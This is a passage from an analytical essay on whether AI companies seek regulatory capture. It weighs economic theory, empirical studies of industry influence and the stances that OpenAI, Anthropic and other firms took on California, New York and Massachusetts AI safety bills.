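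Their model has one dominant firm and many small rivals. Suppose a rule makes each additional unit more expensive for the rivals to produce, and the dominant firm keeps its own output the same. With straight-line supply and demand, the market price then changes as follows:

price rise = rise in rivals' cost per unit × b / (b + d)

Here *b* is how many more units the rivals would supply if the price rose by a dollar, and *d* is how many fewer units buyers would purchase. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its average cost does. If the rule adds $3 to the rivals' costs and *b* is twice *d*, the price rises by $2. A dominant firm whose costs rose by 50 cents would then earn $1.50 more on each unit. But if buyers would give up the product at the slightest increase, *d* is very large and the price hardly moves, so the dominant firm earns about 50 cents less on each unit.

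A safety audit is a fixed cost, the same whether a company answers a million questions or a billion. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs, which rise with output. A rival that pays for its audit and stays in business has little reason to charge more for each answer. The established company benefits mainly if the audit drives competitors out or discourages new ones from starting, so it has little to gain from supporting an audit that every serious competitor can afford.

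Salop and Scheffman also allow that buyers can gain despite paying more, if the change makes them value the product more. A safety test that people trusted might do this for AI. Kahn makes a similar argument about restaurants. Large chains can handle food-safety rules more easily than small cafés, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and their customers are better off with the rules. The comparison fits AI somewhat less well, because only a handful of companies train frontier models and losing one or two would matter much more.

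### An audit that costs $5 million

Suppose the law requires every AI developer to buy an audit that costs $5 million a year. The table shows the audit's cost as a share of revenue, first with no exemption and then with one for firms with revenue below $500 million.

| Yearly revenue | No exemption | Exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | 0% |
| $499 million | 1% | 0% |
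| $501 million | 1% | 1% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Without the exemption, the burden on the smallest firm is 1,000 times as heavy as on the largest. The exemption removes that problem but creates a smaller one at the revenue threshold. If a firm with $499 million in revenue keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it needs another $25 million of revenue to pay for the audit. Some firms might stop growing or sell themselves to a larger company. A charge that rose gradually with revenue would avoid the jump. An exemption also leaves the small firm's model unaudited, which is a real drawback if the model is dangerous.

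Comparing the cost of an audit with revenue can exaggerate the burden on a start-up. A company with $50 million in revenue that trains frontier models must be relying on investors' money. If it spends $1 billion a year, a $5 million audit is 10% of its revenue but only 0.5% of its spending, an annoyance that is unlikely to put it out of business.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, provides a natural experiment on compliance costs because it applied to companies of almost every size. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for technology such as advertising and traffic measurement. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors in the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, and market concentration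 rose by 17%, largely to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, though the effect lasted among advertising suppliers.

Janssen and colleagues, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), found larger effects among 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. GDPR led about a third of the available apps to exit, and the number of new apps entering the store fell by half.

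These results are good evidence that a broad rule can hurt small firms, but much weaker evidence about a law that applies only to the largest AI developers. They also show that a company can gain from a rule it did not seek, since large American technology companies had lobbied to weaken the data-protection law.

The economist Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory, sees the same trade-off in drug approval and banking. In Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he argues that large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a drug safe far more easily than small innovators, and that the Dodd-Frank Act led many smaller banks to exit. His point about Dodd-Frank gives some support to Andreessen's story about banking, although the number of American banks had been falling since the 1980s. Peltzman accepts that such rules may still be good for health or safety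 on balance.

### What would prove capture

After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss of Harvard noticed that commentators were blaming captured regulators for almost everything, usually with little evidence. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, proposed a stricter standard. Someone who alleges capture should:

1. state what the public interest is, in a form that other people could show to be wrong;
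2. show that policy moved away from it and towards the interests of the industry;
3. show that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the change.

Critics often skip the third step and offer a motive instead. Carpenter and Moss compare this to a murder inquiry in which neighbours heard the victim arguing with his son. The police should investigate the son, but the argument alone would not convict him. Showing that companies benefited is not enough either. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll, who observed that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone looking for winners is almost certain to find some.

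Even famous examples of regulatory capture can fall short of proof. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, predicting that the commission would come to see things as the railways did. Scholars have quoted his letter ever since as proof that the commission was captured, but it only records what one observer with a stake in the outcome expected. Carpenter and Moss think the old Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to meeting their standard for capture, but they find proof of intent elusive there too.

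The same standard applies to entry-barrier and corrosive capture. One way to weaken rules is preemption, in which federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. Moss and Carpenter judge that industry pressure to reduce regulation is now probably much more common than pressure to expand it. Specialists interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* also mostly feared that rules would be missing, weak or lopsided. Both are reasons for some initial doubt when someone accuses a company of seeking strict rules, but they can't settle any particular case.

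Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than having no rule, from weak capture, in which the industry has made the rule worse but it still does some good. Proving that Anthropic had bent a testing law in its own favour would therefore not be enough to show that the law should be repealed, because it might be better to repair it.

Their standard is hard to apply to AI because people disagree about the first step, identifying the public interest. A strict testing law serves the public if frontier models could kill thousands of people, but is mostly a burden if they couldn't. A critic therefore has to take a position on the danger before calling the law captured. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that the public interest could be read from statutes Congress has passed. This works well for an agency that neglects its legal duties, but helps little when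 people are still arguing about which statute to pass.

Under this definition, a company captures policy only if it knowingly pushes it away from the public interest. A company that profited from a bad rule it sincerely believed in would therefore not meet the definition, even though the public would still have the bad rule.

### Testing Amodei's reply to Baker

When Gavin Baker criticized Dario Amodei in August 2026, he repeated a claim from people he trusted that Amodei expected Anthropic to become perhaps the only private company in the world. Anthropic's head of communications called this "complete and utter nonsense", and Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not addressed it himself. Outsiders cannot determine whether the claim is true, but they can check what Amodei wrote about policy.

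Amodei claimed that Anthropic's proposals favour smaller competitors. His first example was SB 53, which he said would "completely exempt" companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

The text of the law, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces, is less generous. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or starts to. A *large* frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliated companies. Several duties apply to frontier developers of any size:

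- They must publish a short report with each new frontier model, giving such things as its release date, its intended uses and any restrictions on using it.
- They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.
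- They must not punish safety staff who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law, and must inform those staff of their rights.

A California State Assembly analysis likewise describes a "less stringent transparency report" for developers below $500 million, so Amodei was wrong to call the exemption complete.

The error doesn't weaken his argument much. Most of the short report is information that a company would put on its website anyway. Only large developers have to publish a full safety framework, review it every year, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and report regularly on risks from models they use internally. The state's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, also apply only to them. A company that never trains a model above the computing threshold has none of these duties, whatever its revenue. Eric Miller's example in the Washington Examiner,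 a ten-person start-up that can't cope with a complex compliance regime, would almost certainly fall outside SB 53.

From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions that set SB 53's thresholds, after hearing from companies, academics and the open-source community, among others. According to the law's opening findings, smaller companies' models may also become dangerous enough to need further legislation. Lobbying for a lower threshold would be an obvious way for a large developer to use SB 53 against its rivals.

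Amodei's claim is less convincing for testing. He wrote that Anthropic favours more rigorous tests for frontier models than for those behind the frontier, which helps challengers while they are behind. But once a challenger catches up and threatens the leaders, it faces the same tests as they do, possibly with a hundredth of their revenue. An exemption based on revenue rather than capability would still protect it.

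The problem is worse for open-weight models, which Amodei also wants tested as they approach the frontier. A company that sells access to a closed model can add filters that block dangerous requests. Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) explains that users of an open model can easily remove these filters, and that someone who has the weights can always find a way around the safeguards trained into the model itself. If a regulator approved only models whose safeguards hold up against a determined user, a closed model could pass while an open model with the same abilities would fail.

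Such a test could keep the most capable open-weight models off the market even if no law mentioned them. It would also respond to a real difference in risk. As in Yandle's alliance, a safety campaigner and a company that sells closed models could both support the test for their own reasons, and the text of the rule would be the same either way.

In July 2026, 235 companies signed a letter organised by Microsoft in defence of open weights, but Anthropic did not sign and published its own position three days later (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Amodei says he never wanted a ban (State of AI, *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic*, 2026). The signatories had interests too. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips on which people run open models.

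Amodei's third example was a proposal to control the pace of the best models while leaving alone the companies that are catching up. He said this would hurt the frontier companies' business. That is plausible but not certain, since Salop and Scheffman show that higher costs for everyone can raise an industry's profits if newcomers can't get in. Companies that agreed to slow down might also save a lot of money by not racing one another. But in Amodei's version their competitors could use the time to catch up, so it would not work well as a cartel. The leaders would benefit more from a pause that also applied to their challengers.

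He also supports a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body like FINRA, the private organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. If the largest AI developers paid for such a body and held most of the votes, they could gain the control over who enters the market that Stigler expected industries to seek, depending on how the body was set up.

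Amodei thinks AI concentrates power whether or not anyone regulates it. He attributes this to scaling laws, the tendency of models to improve as developers put more resources into them, according to *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026). If he is right, a market with three or four frontier companies is not in itself evidence of capture. To show capture, one would have to compare that market with the one that would have existed without the rule.

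### Is AI safety especially easy to capture?

In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), Thomas Metcalf argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture, by which he means that powerful organisations use regulations to enrich themselves unjustly. He describes the harms and injustices that captured safety rules would probably cause, and criticises several proposals for preventing them.

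His worry is reasonable. As the R Street Institute points out, AI systems are so technical that officials must rely on AI companies' expertise, and entrepreneurs who have not yet started a company have nobody to lobby for them. Public fear also makes it easier to pass rules that few people have examined closely.

Metcalf's argument gives a reason to investigate capture, but it doesn't show that capture has happened. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, that would require showing that a particular rule departs from the public interest and that companies meant it to. The claim that AI is *especially* vulnerable also needs a comparison with other technical industries, such as medicines or nuclear power. And companies could use their advantage in expertise to weaken a rule as easily as to obtain a strict one, because an official who can't tell when a test is too hard would probably also miss one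 that is too easy.

### Observations that would help

A company that wants to keep out competitors and a company that is honestly worried will behave in the same way as long as one rule serves both purposes. The useful evidence comes from situations in which the purposes conflict:

- The government offers to pay for small firms' audits. A worried company has no reason to object, but one that wanted the audit as a barrier has just lost the benefit.
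- A legislator proposes moving a threshold. A company seeking an entry barrier would want it low enough to catch its rivals, and a company seeking corrosive capture would want it high enough to leave out its own products. Support for a threshold that covers the company and few of its competitors points towards sincere concern.
- Private letters and draft amendments become public. Corrosive capture should appear as public support for regulation combined with private requests for smaller penalties, narrower definitions or fewer inspectors.
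- The company falls behind. Strict rules for new frontier models would then protect its rivals' lead, so a company that had wanted them as a barrier should lose interest, while a worried one should keep asking for them.
- The rule passes and needs money to enforce it. Companies that wanted a weak rule should resist funding competent inspectors, and companies that wanted a barrier may be happy with slow ones. A worried company should want inspectors who are quick as well as strict, even when they are inspecting its own models.

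## Interviews and coded documents on industry influence

Researchers can rarely see the private letters and draft amendments that would settle what a company wants, so they have worked from interviews, news reports, hearing transcripts, comments sent to regulators and companies' public statements. Five studies of such material since 2024 mostly describe companies trying to prevent or soften rules, although some of the studies had no way of recording companies that sought new or stricter ones.

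### What policy experts fear

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and three colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staffers, five with researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups or a foundation. The team did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI models.

The interviewer showed the experts a table of ways in which an industry can influence policy, invited them to add others, and asked which mattered most for AI. Two of the authors then coded the transcripts independently, which means that they assigned labels to what the experts had said. They report very high agreement but give no figure for it. These channels came up most often:

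| Channel | What companies do | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer discussion towards some problems and solutions and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, hold private meetings, speak at hearings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence researchers, who then influence policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
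| Media capture | Influence journalists and what they publish | 7 |

Experts said companies set the agenda in several ways, such as by warning that regulation would mean losing an arms race with China and by publishing voluntary safety policies that then become the starting point for law. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue about technical details, where officials are at a disadvantage.

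Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two doubted that it was happening. One said that developers had no reason yet to build regulatory barriers because they had not successfully commercialised their products. That argument no longer holds, because developers now have plenty of paying customers. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when training a model costs a billion dollars. This argument is better, since the cost of training already keeps most rivals out, but it doesn't apply to a small company that adapts someone else's open-weight model.

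The former staffer's account was closer to the capture explanation. A large company may want the law to require what it already does, because such a law costs it little and forces competitors to do the same.

The experts also disagreed about why companies sometimes ask for regulation. One believed that some companies really care about public health and safety. Another thought sincere companies exist but that more self-interested ones can co-opt their proposals, "accidentally or purposely". This is roughly Yandle's alliance within a single industry.

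Wei and his colleagues themselves call the sincerity of some talk about capture "questionable", particularly when companies make accusations that seem to serve their own interests. Their examples include Andreessen and his firm. It is fair to point out that a venture capital firm may gain when a rule fails, but the paper offers no other evidence of insincerity.

Interviews show what well-placed people believe about influence, which is different from observing it. Some of these experts had seen it at first hand, including one who had attended dinners that stretched the limits on gifts to officials. Others may have been repeating what they had read. People who are shown a list of channels are also likely to recognise some of them. The study covered only harmful influence by companies, so it provides no evidence on whether campaigners or foundations use the same methods. Most of the interviewees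 did not believe industry had already captured American AI policy, although many were worried about how much influence it had.

### Counting capture in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, coded 100 news articles and found 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms. They list 27 such mechanisms, from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring events. Seventy-five of the articles were Reuters reports published around four events: the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. The team drew the other 25 at random from a collection it had built up through its own reading.

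The largest group of mechanisms consisted of attempts to shape public debate and knowledge. The next largest was "elusion of law", which includes disregarding or misinterpreting existing laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour. Including this group stretches the usual meaning of capture, because a company that breaks copyright law has not necessarily influenced any regulator. The arguments that most often accompanied the mechanisms were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15).

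The counts depend heavily on who chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the team collected but only 3% of the Reuters reports. For the "revolving door", in which people move between government and the companies it regulates, the figures were 24% and 5%. Reuters is the better sample, but journalists also choose what to cover, and they usually don't report that a company complied with a privacy law, only that one violated it.

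The researchers further narrowed the Reuters reports by searching their headlines for certain words, including "antitrust", which would have brought in legal disputes, and the names of eight technology companies. Anthropic was not among the eight, so a report would have been excluded if "Anthropic" was the only relevant word in its headline. The study therefore provides little evidence about the company that Sacks accused.

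Two people coded each article separately and then discussed their differences. Before the discussion, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had no mechanism in common for 35. In one case, a coder saw a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of the German government. The team later narrowed the definition to explicit threats and dropped the label. Discussion can correct mistakes like this, but the coders disagreed so often at first that another team could easily have reached a different total.

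A bigger problem is that some of the labels assume what a critic would need to prove:

- *Lobbying* counts as a capture mechanism whatever the company asks for. A company that lobbied for a strict and useful safety law would add to the total.
- *Misinterpreting laws* includes intentional misrepresentation, but a news report seldom reveals whether a company's lawyers believed their own argument.
- *Hyping technologies* covers speculative claims about what AI can do, while *undermining risks* covers playing down its harms. An executive who predicts dangerously powerful AI could receive the first label, and one who dismisses the prediction could receive the second.

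Such broad labels help explain why only 11 articles were coded as "no capture". Coding an article as capture falls far short of Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof. Birhane and colleagues say that their study does not measure how much capture occurs or how it affects regulation, yet they conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency, which is much stronger than their data can support. The articles do show that complaints about red tape and lost innovation are common in reporting on AI policy, but not whether those complaints are sincere or correct.

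### What senators and regulators hear

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six hearings on the "Oversight of AI" that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach, who did the coding alone, grouped short passages by theme and identified three beliefs that industry witnesses expressed and senators accepted: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American AI companies advance American values.

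Leach argues that these beliefs rule out some policies before anyone has debated them. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush. Legislators who think AI development can't be stopped will probably not spend much time on laws to halt it.

The hearings are weaker evidence that senators got these beliefs from the industry. Leach quotes William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, saying that the AI genie "is already out of the bottle", and then quotes Senator Cory Booker using the same image, but Booker used it at the first hearing and Dally at the third. The highest estimate of AI's benefits, $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

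Leach also describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but the paper's table lists only eight of the 21 as belonging to that industry alone. The rest include media executives, academics, a state official and former employees of AI companies. The table classifies Gary Marcus and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio as both academic and industry witnesses, though neither testified to offer reassurance. A study would have to compare what senators said before and after hearing industry testimony to show that it changed their minds.

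Companies can also influence regulators in writing. American agencies considering a new rule usually have to invite public comments and take them into account. Some scholars worry about "information capture", in which companies submit so much technical material that they gain an advantage over everyone else. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information related to AI. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

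In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Commenters of all types commonly cited their own work, but 38 of them accounted for 55% of these self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations.

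Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. However, they discarded supplementary attachments, such as reports and research papers, to focus on what commenters themselves had written. This leaves an important gap, because a company that wanted to bury an agency in technical material might well have put it in an attachment.

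The study's interpretation of motives is more doubtful. It describes businesses as "issue advocates", who use evidence to narrow a regulator's choices, and civil society groups as "honest brokers", who widen them. But it did not record what each commenter asked for, and a campaign group can cite fifty sources that all support its own position. A business explaining what a rule would cost it may have only its own accounts to cite. The business category also covers firms of every kind, some of which may want tighter limits on AI companies. The study also did not measure whether any comment affected a rule.

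### Safety work as an argument against rules

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that safety work can help a company avoid regulation. Critics who call AI warnings a route to strict regulation rarely consider this possibility. The paper builds on a 2003 analysis by the legal scholar Tim Wu, who described how the designers of file-sharing networks tried to write software that copyright law would not reach.

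Some of their examples concern laws that already exist or are close to passing. One involves federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays on users' devices. This can protect privacy, but the company never holds the data. In 2021 Google told the European Union that giving priority to such techniques would make it difficult to comply with the draft AI Act's dataset requirements.

Other examples concern future laws. In 2024 Anthropic responded to SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large models, by saying that the science of testing models was still young, which was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had suggested in 2023 that governments should help testing practices to mature. Both companies, along with Google DeepMind, also wrote voluntary policies that promise safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of capability. Yew and Judge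 think that such policies make companies look like the natural authorities on safety and make binding rules seem less necessary.

Their argument is more careful than most accusations of capture because it concerns how a technology helps a company legally. They don't claim the tools fail to protect people. The owner of a safety test can use it to argue against legislation even if the test is rigorous.

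But they chose their examples to illustrate a theory, and a search for counterexamples would have found some. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish the kind of safety framework that the leading companies first wrote voluntarily, so in that case voluntary policies led to a law instead of replacing one. The former congressional staffer would also have predicted this law, since it requires the leaders to do something they were already doing, although its lighter duties for smaller developers limit the harm to rivals.

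Anthropic's "too early" objection could have been an honest judgement or an excuse for delay. One way to tell is whether the company later accepts testing rules. By 2026 Amodei was asking for independent tests of frontier models, which suggests the objection was at least partly about timing, though the company still benefited from the delay.

### Weak rules for everyone or strict rules for rivals

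The studies with evidence on the direction of industry influence all indicate that it is mainly towards weaker rules. The experts feared this most, and the most common arguments in the news articles were complaints about too much regulation. In the Senate hearings, an IBM witness asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses of AI rather than of the technology itself. Together, these findings are evidence of corrosive capture, or at least of attempts at it.

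The agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them would have had trouble detecting entry-barrier capture, in which a company asks for strict rules that would burden its rivals. None of the 27 mechanisms in the news study describes this. The study of public comments did not record which rules the commenters wanted, and Yew and Judge were looking specifically for ways industry avoids regulation. The licensing agency that Altman proposed at the first hearing does not fit easily into Leach's three themes.

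The interviews for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* are better evidence on this point. The paper lists both high barriers to entry and weak rules as possible results of capture, and the experts were free to talk about either. Most of them chose weak rules, which counts against the idea that AI companies generally want strict ones. But these are the opinions of a small group in early 2024 that included no start-up founders, who would probably be the first to notice a barrier.

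The studies are also not independent of each other. Birhane and colleagues cite the interviews, and Tran and colleagues cite the interviews, the news study, and Yew and Judge's work. Several also start from the same comparison between AI companies and the tobacco industry. Researchers who expect AI companies to behave like tobacco companies may be quicker to notice attempts to weaken rules than attempts to strengthen them.

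Even with perfect records, people would disagree about which kind of capture they showed. Google asked the European Union to exclude open-source software from the AI Act, and the final law exempts much of it. Yew and Judge treat this as a company gaining relief from regulation. An investor in open-weight models could see the same exemption as protection against capture, because it spares the rivals of closed models compliance costs. Which description is right depends largely on how dangerous open-weight models are, which none of these studies assessed.

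The industry's general preference for weaker rules is also a poor guide to Anthropic, which has publicly asked for some regulation. A congressional staffer told the interviewers that trade associations generally lobby against any rules for general-purpose AI, so a company that supports such rules is unusual. Its support could still be insincere, since Wei and his colleagues, citing press reports, write that many companies that favour regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

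## What AI companies asked for, bill by bill

Bills are specific, so a company's response to them is a useful check on its speeches. OpenAI was the first leading AI company to ask Congress for strict rules, and the first whose lobbying documents reached the press.

### OpenAI in Washington and Europe

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability. The agency would be able to revoke the licence of a company that broke safety standards, and independent auditors would check compliance. Altman asked the senators not to slow down small start-ups or open-source projects, which he expected to fall below the threshold.

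Eight days later, in London, he said that OpenAI would try to comply with the European Union's AI Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't. He took this back within two days. In June, TIME published a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in September 2022, when they were considering whether to classify some general-purpose systems as "high-risk", which would bring duties on testing, record-keeping and human oversight. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, then its main language model, was not high-risk in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved that month did not classify general-purpose models as high-risk in general, but gave their makers a separate set of duties. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter duties on these makers.

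The paper does not clearly show that OpenAI asked for regulation in public while fighting it in private. OpenAI wrote it eight months before Altman's testimony and before releasing ChatGPT, so the company may have changed its mind in between. The London remark is better evidence, because Altman made it only a week after asking senators for a licensing agency. His two positions are consistent if he thought that GPT-3 was harmless and that its successors might not be. They would also fit a company that wanted strict rules for future models and light ones for the models it was selling.

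Entry-barrier capture predicts that OpenAI would accept the high-risk label in Europe, since smaller rivals would have found it harder to bear. OpenAI instead resisted the label, as corrosive capture predicts. The licensing proposal in Washington fits entry-barrier capture much better and is probably the best evidence for it in the dispute.

But in May 2025 Altman reversed his position, telling another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. By then OpenAI was much larger and had more competitors, so a licensing barrier should have benefited it more than in 2023. Models were also more capable, so fear of dangerous models should have grown too. The change of administration explains the reversal better than either motive, since the new one disliked AI regulation and the old one had been open to it.

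### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 was the first American bill imposing binding safety duties on frontier developers to reach a governor's desk. It covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules.

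OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz all opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate frontier models and that a state law would drive talent out of California. Meta warned that developers would stop releasing open-weight models if courts could hold them liable for what others did with modified copies. Andreessen Horowitz made a similar argument on behalf of start-ups. Elon Musk supported the bill, although it would have covered his company, xAI.

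Anthropic took a position in between, offering in July to support the bill if the legislature removed a proposed new state agency and limited the state's power to punish a company before a catastrophe had occurred. The legislature accepted much of this, and in August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

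OpenAI and Google both fought this bill, even though by Meta's account it would have discouraged a competitor that gave its models away. Their opposition is evidence against the claim that large companies wanted strict rules as a barrier to entry, but it is weak evidence. The $100 million threshold left out almost every start-up, so the two companies would have taken on real duties while hindering few rivals. Even a company that wanted a barrier might have decided that this one wasn't worth those duties.

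Corrosive capture predicts the four companies' opposition and also Anthropic's amendments, which weakened enforcement. It explains Amodei's letter less well, because a company that only wanted weak rules could have secured the amendments and then stayed silent while its larger competitors defeated the bill.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

SB 53 replaced most of these duties with disclosure, and the companies disagreed over the bill. Anthropic (2025) endorsed it on 8 September 2025, saying that it had considered the lessons of SB 1047 and that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". NBC News reported that Anthropic was the first major technology company to endorse it. The opponents included two trade groups, the Consumer Technology Association and the Chamber of Progress, according to *Anthropic Backs California’s AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition*.

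OpenAI didn't endorse SB 53. In August it had asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with the federal government. Meta lobbied against the bill, then called it a positive step after Newsom signed it. Google largely left the argument to trade groups. Andreessen Horowitz argued that state laws of this kind might be unconstitutional. When SB 53 passed, the firm's head of government affairs praised its provisions for start-ups but warned that it could entrench the biggest companies, most of which had not supported it.

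Supporting SB 53 required little of Anthropic, which already published a safety policy. Amodei had pointed out three months earlier that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also published such policies, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. Neither OpenAI nor Google supported the bill, so how little the bill required can't fully explain Anthropic's support.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 had heavier fines than SB 53 and would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Andreessen Horowitz and the AI Alliance, an industry group that includes Meta, attacked it. Anthropic took no official position at that stage, but Jack Clark complained that the bill was too broad and that its fines could endanger smaller companies. This surprised one of the bill's sponsors, who had designed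 it to exclude small companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic then both expressed support while asking for a federal law.

| Company | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked for other commitments to count as compliance | Supported the final version |
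| Google | Opposed | No endorsement; trade groups opposed | No prominent position |
| Meta | Opposed | Lobbied against, then welcomed | Belongs to a group that opposed |
| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then gave qualified support | Endorsed | Criticised an early version, supported the final one |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Criticised | Opposed |

The companies' support grew as the bills got weaker, which is roughly what corrosive capture predicts. One would expect the same from companies that sincerely thought the early bills were badly designed. Entry-barrier capture fits less well, because it predicts that large developers would favour the strict bills and start-up investors would oppose them, and only the prediction about investors came true.

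Clark's remark about fines does not fit neatly with any account of Anthropic's motives. A company that wanted to burden its smaller rivals would be unlikely to complain that a bill burdened them. But large companies often speak up for small ones when they want lower fines for themselves. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had helped to pass RAISE, which fairly describes its role in December 2025 but leaves out its position the previous June.

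### Massachusetts

A bill before the Massachusetts Senate in 2026 would go beyond disclosure by requiring developers to hire independent evaluators to assess their models for catastrophic risks every four months. Anthropic broke with other tech giants over the bill, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

Regular outside evaluations are a fixed cost, so a large company could use them against a smaller one. If the industry's general strategy were to use regulation to keep out competitors, the largest companies should all have supported the proposal. Their split suggests that most of them expected the evaluations to cost them more than they would gain from burdening rivals. Anthropic's position is harder to interpret. A company with large safety teams would find frequent evaluations easier than its peers would, and its customers may pay extra for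 a developer with a reputation for caution. Anthropic had also been asking Congress for outside evaluations since June.

### Amodei's June essay

Until 2026, Anthropic had mostly asked for transparency. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that transparency was no longer enough. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model so good at finding security flaws that he thought it endangered banks and public infrastructure. He expected biological risks to follow soon.

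He compared frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration certifies, and proposed a similar system. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorised and inspected. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release.

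Amodei also asked for safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Anthropic had reason to want them. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted that the company was fighting the Pentagon in court over a decision to blacklist it as a supply-chain risk, and was preparing to go public.

On preemption, Anthropic told Congress on 10 June to leave state AI laws alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). Quartz (2026) described the condition as a federal law at least as rigorous as Anthropic's own proposal. That made the proposal the minimum standard for any federal law the company would accept in place of the state laws.

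OpenAI published a federal framework in the same month. Under its approach, which it called "reverse federalism," Congress would copy SB 53, RAISE and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, into federal law and then preempt the states. OpenAI also wanted a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observed that most of the commentary was about why OpenAI had written the framework, and then discussed the framework's contents.

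By the summer, both companies were asking for federal regulation and were prepared to see it replace some state laws, though Anthropic was asking for more in return. Entry-barrier capture fits Anthropic's June proposal fairly well, because compulsory testing and government permission to release are what critics of licensing fear most. However, the proposal limited both requirements to models above a computing threshold.

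### The call to slow down
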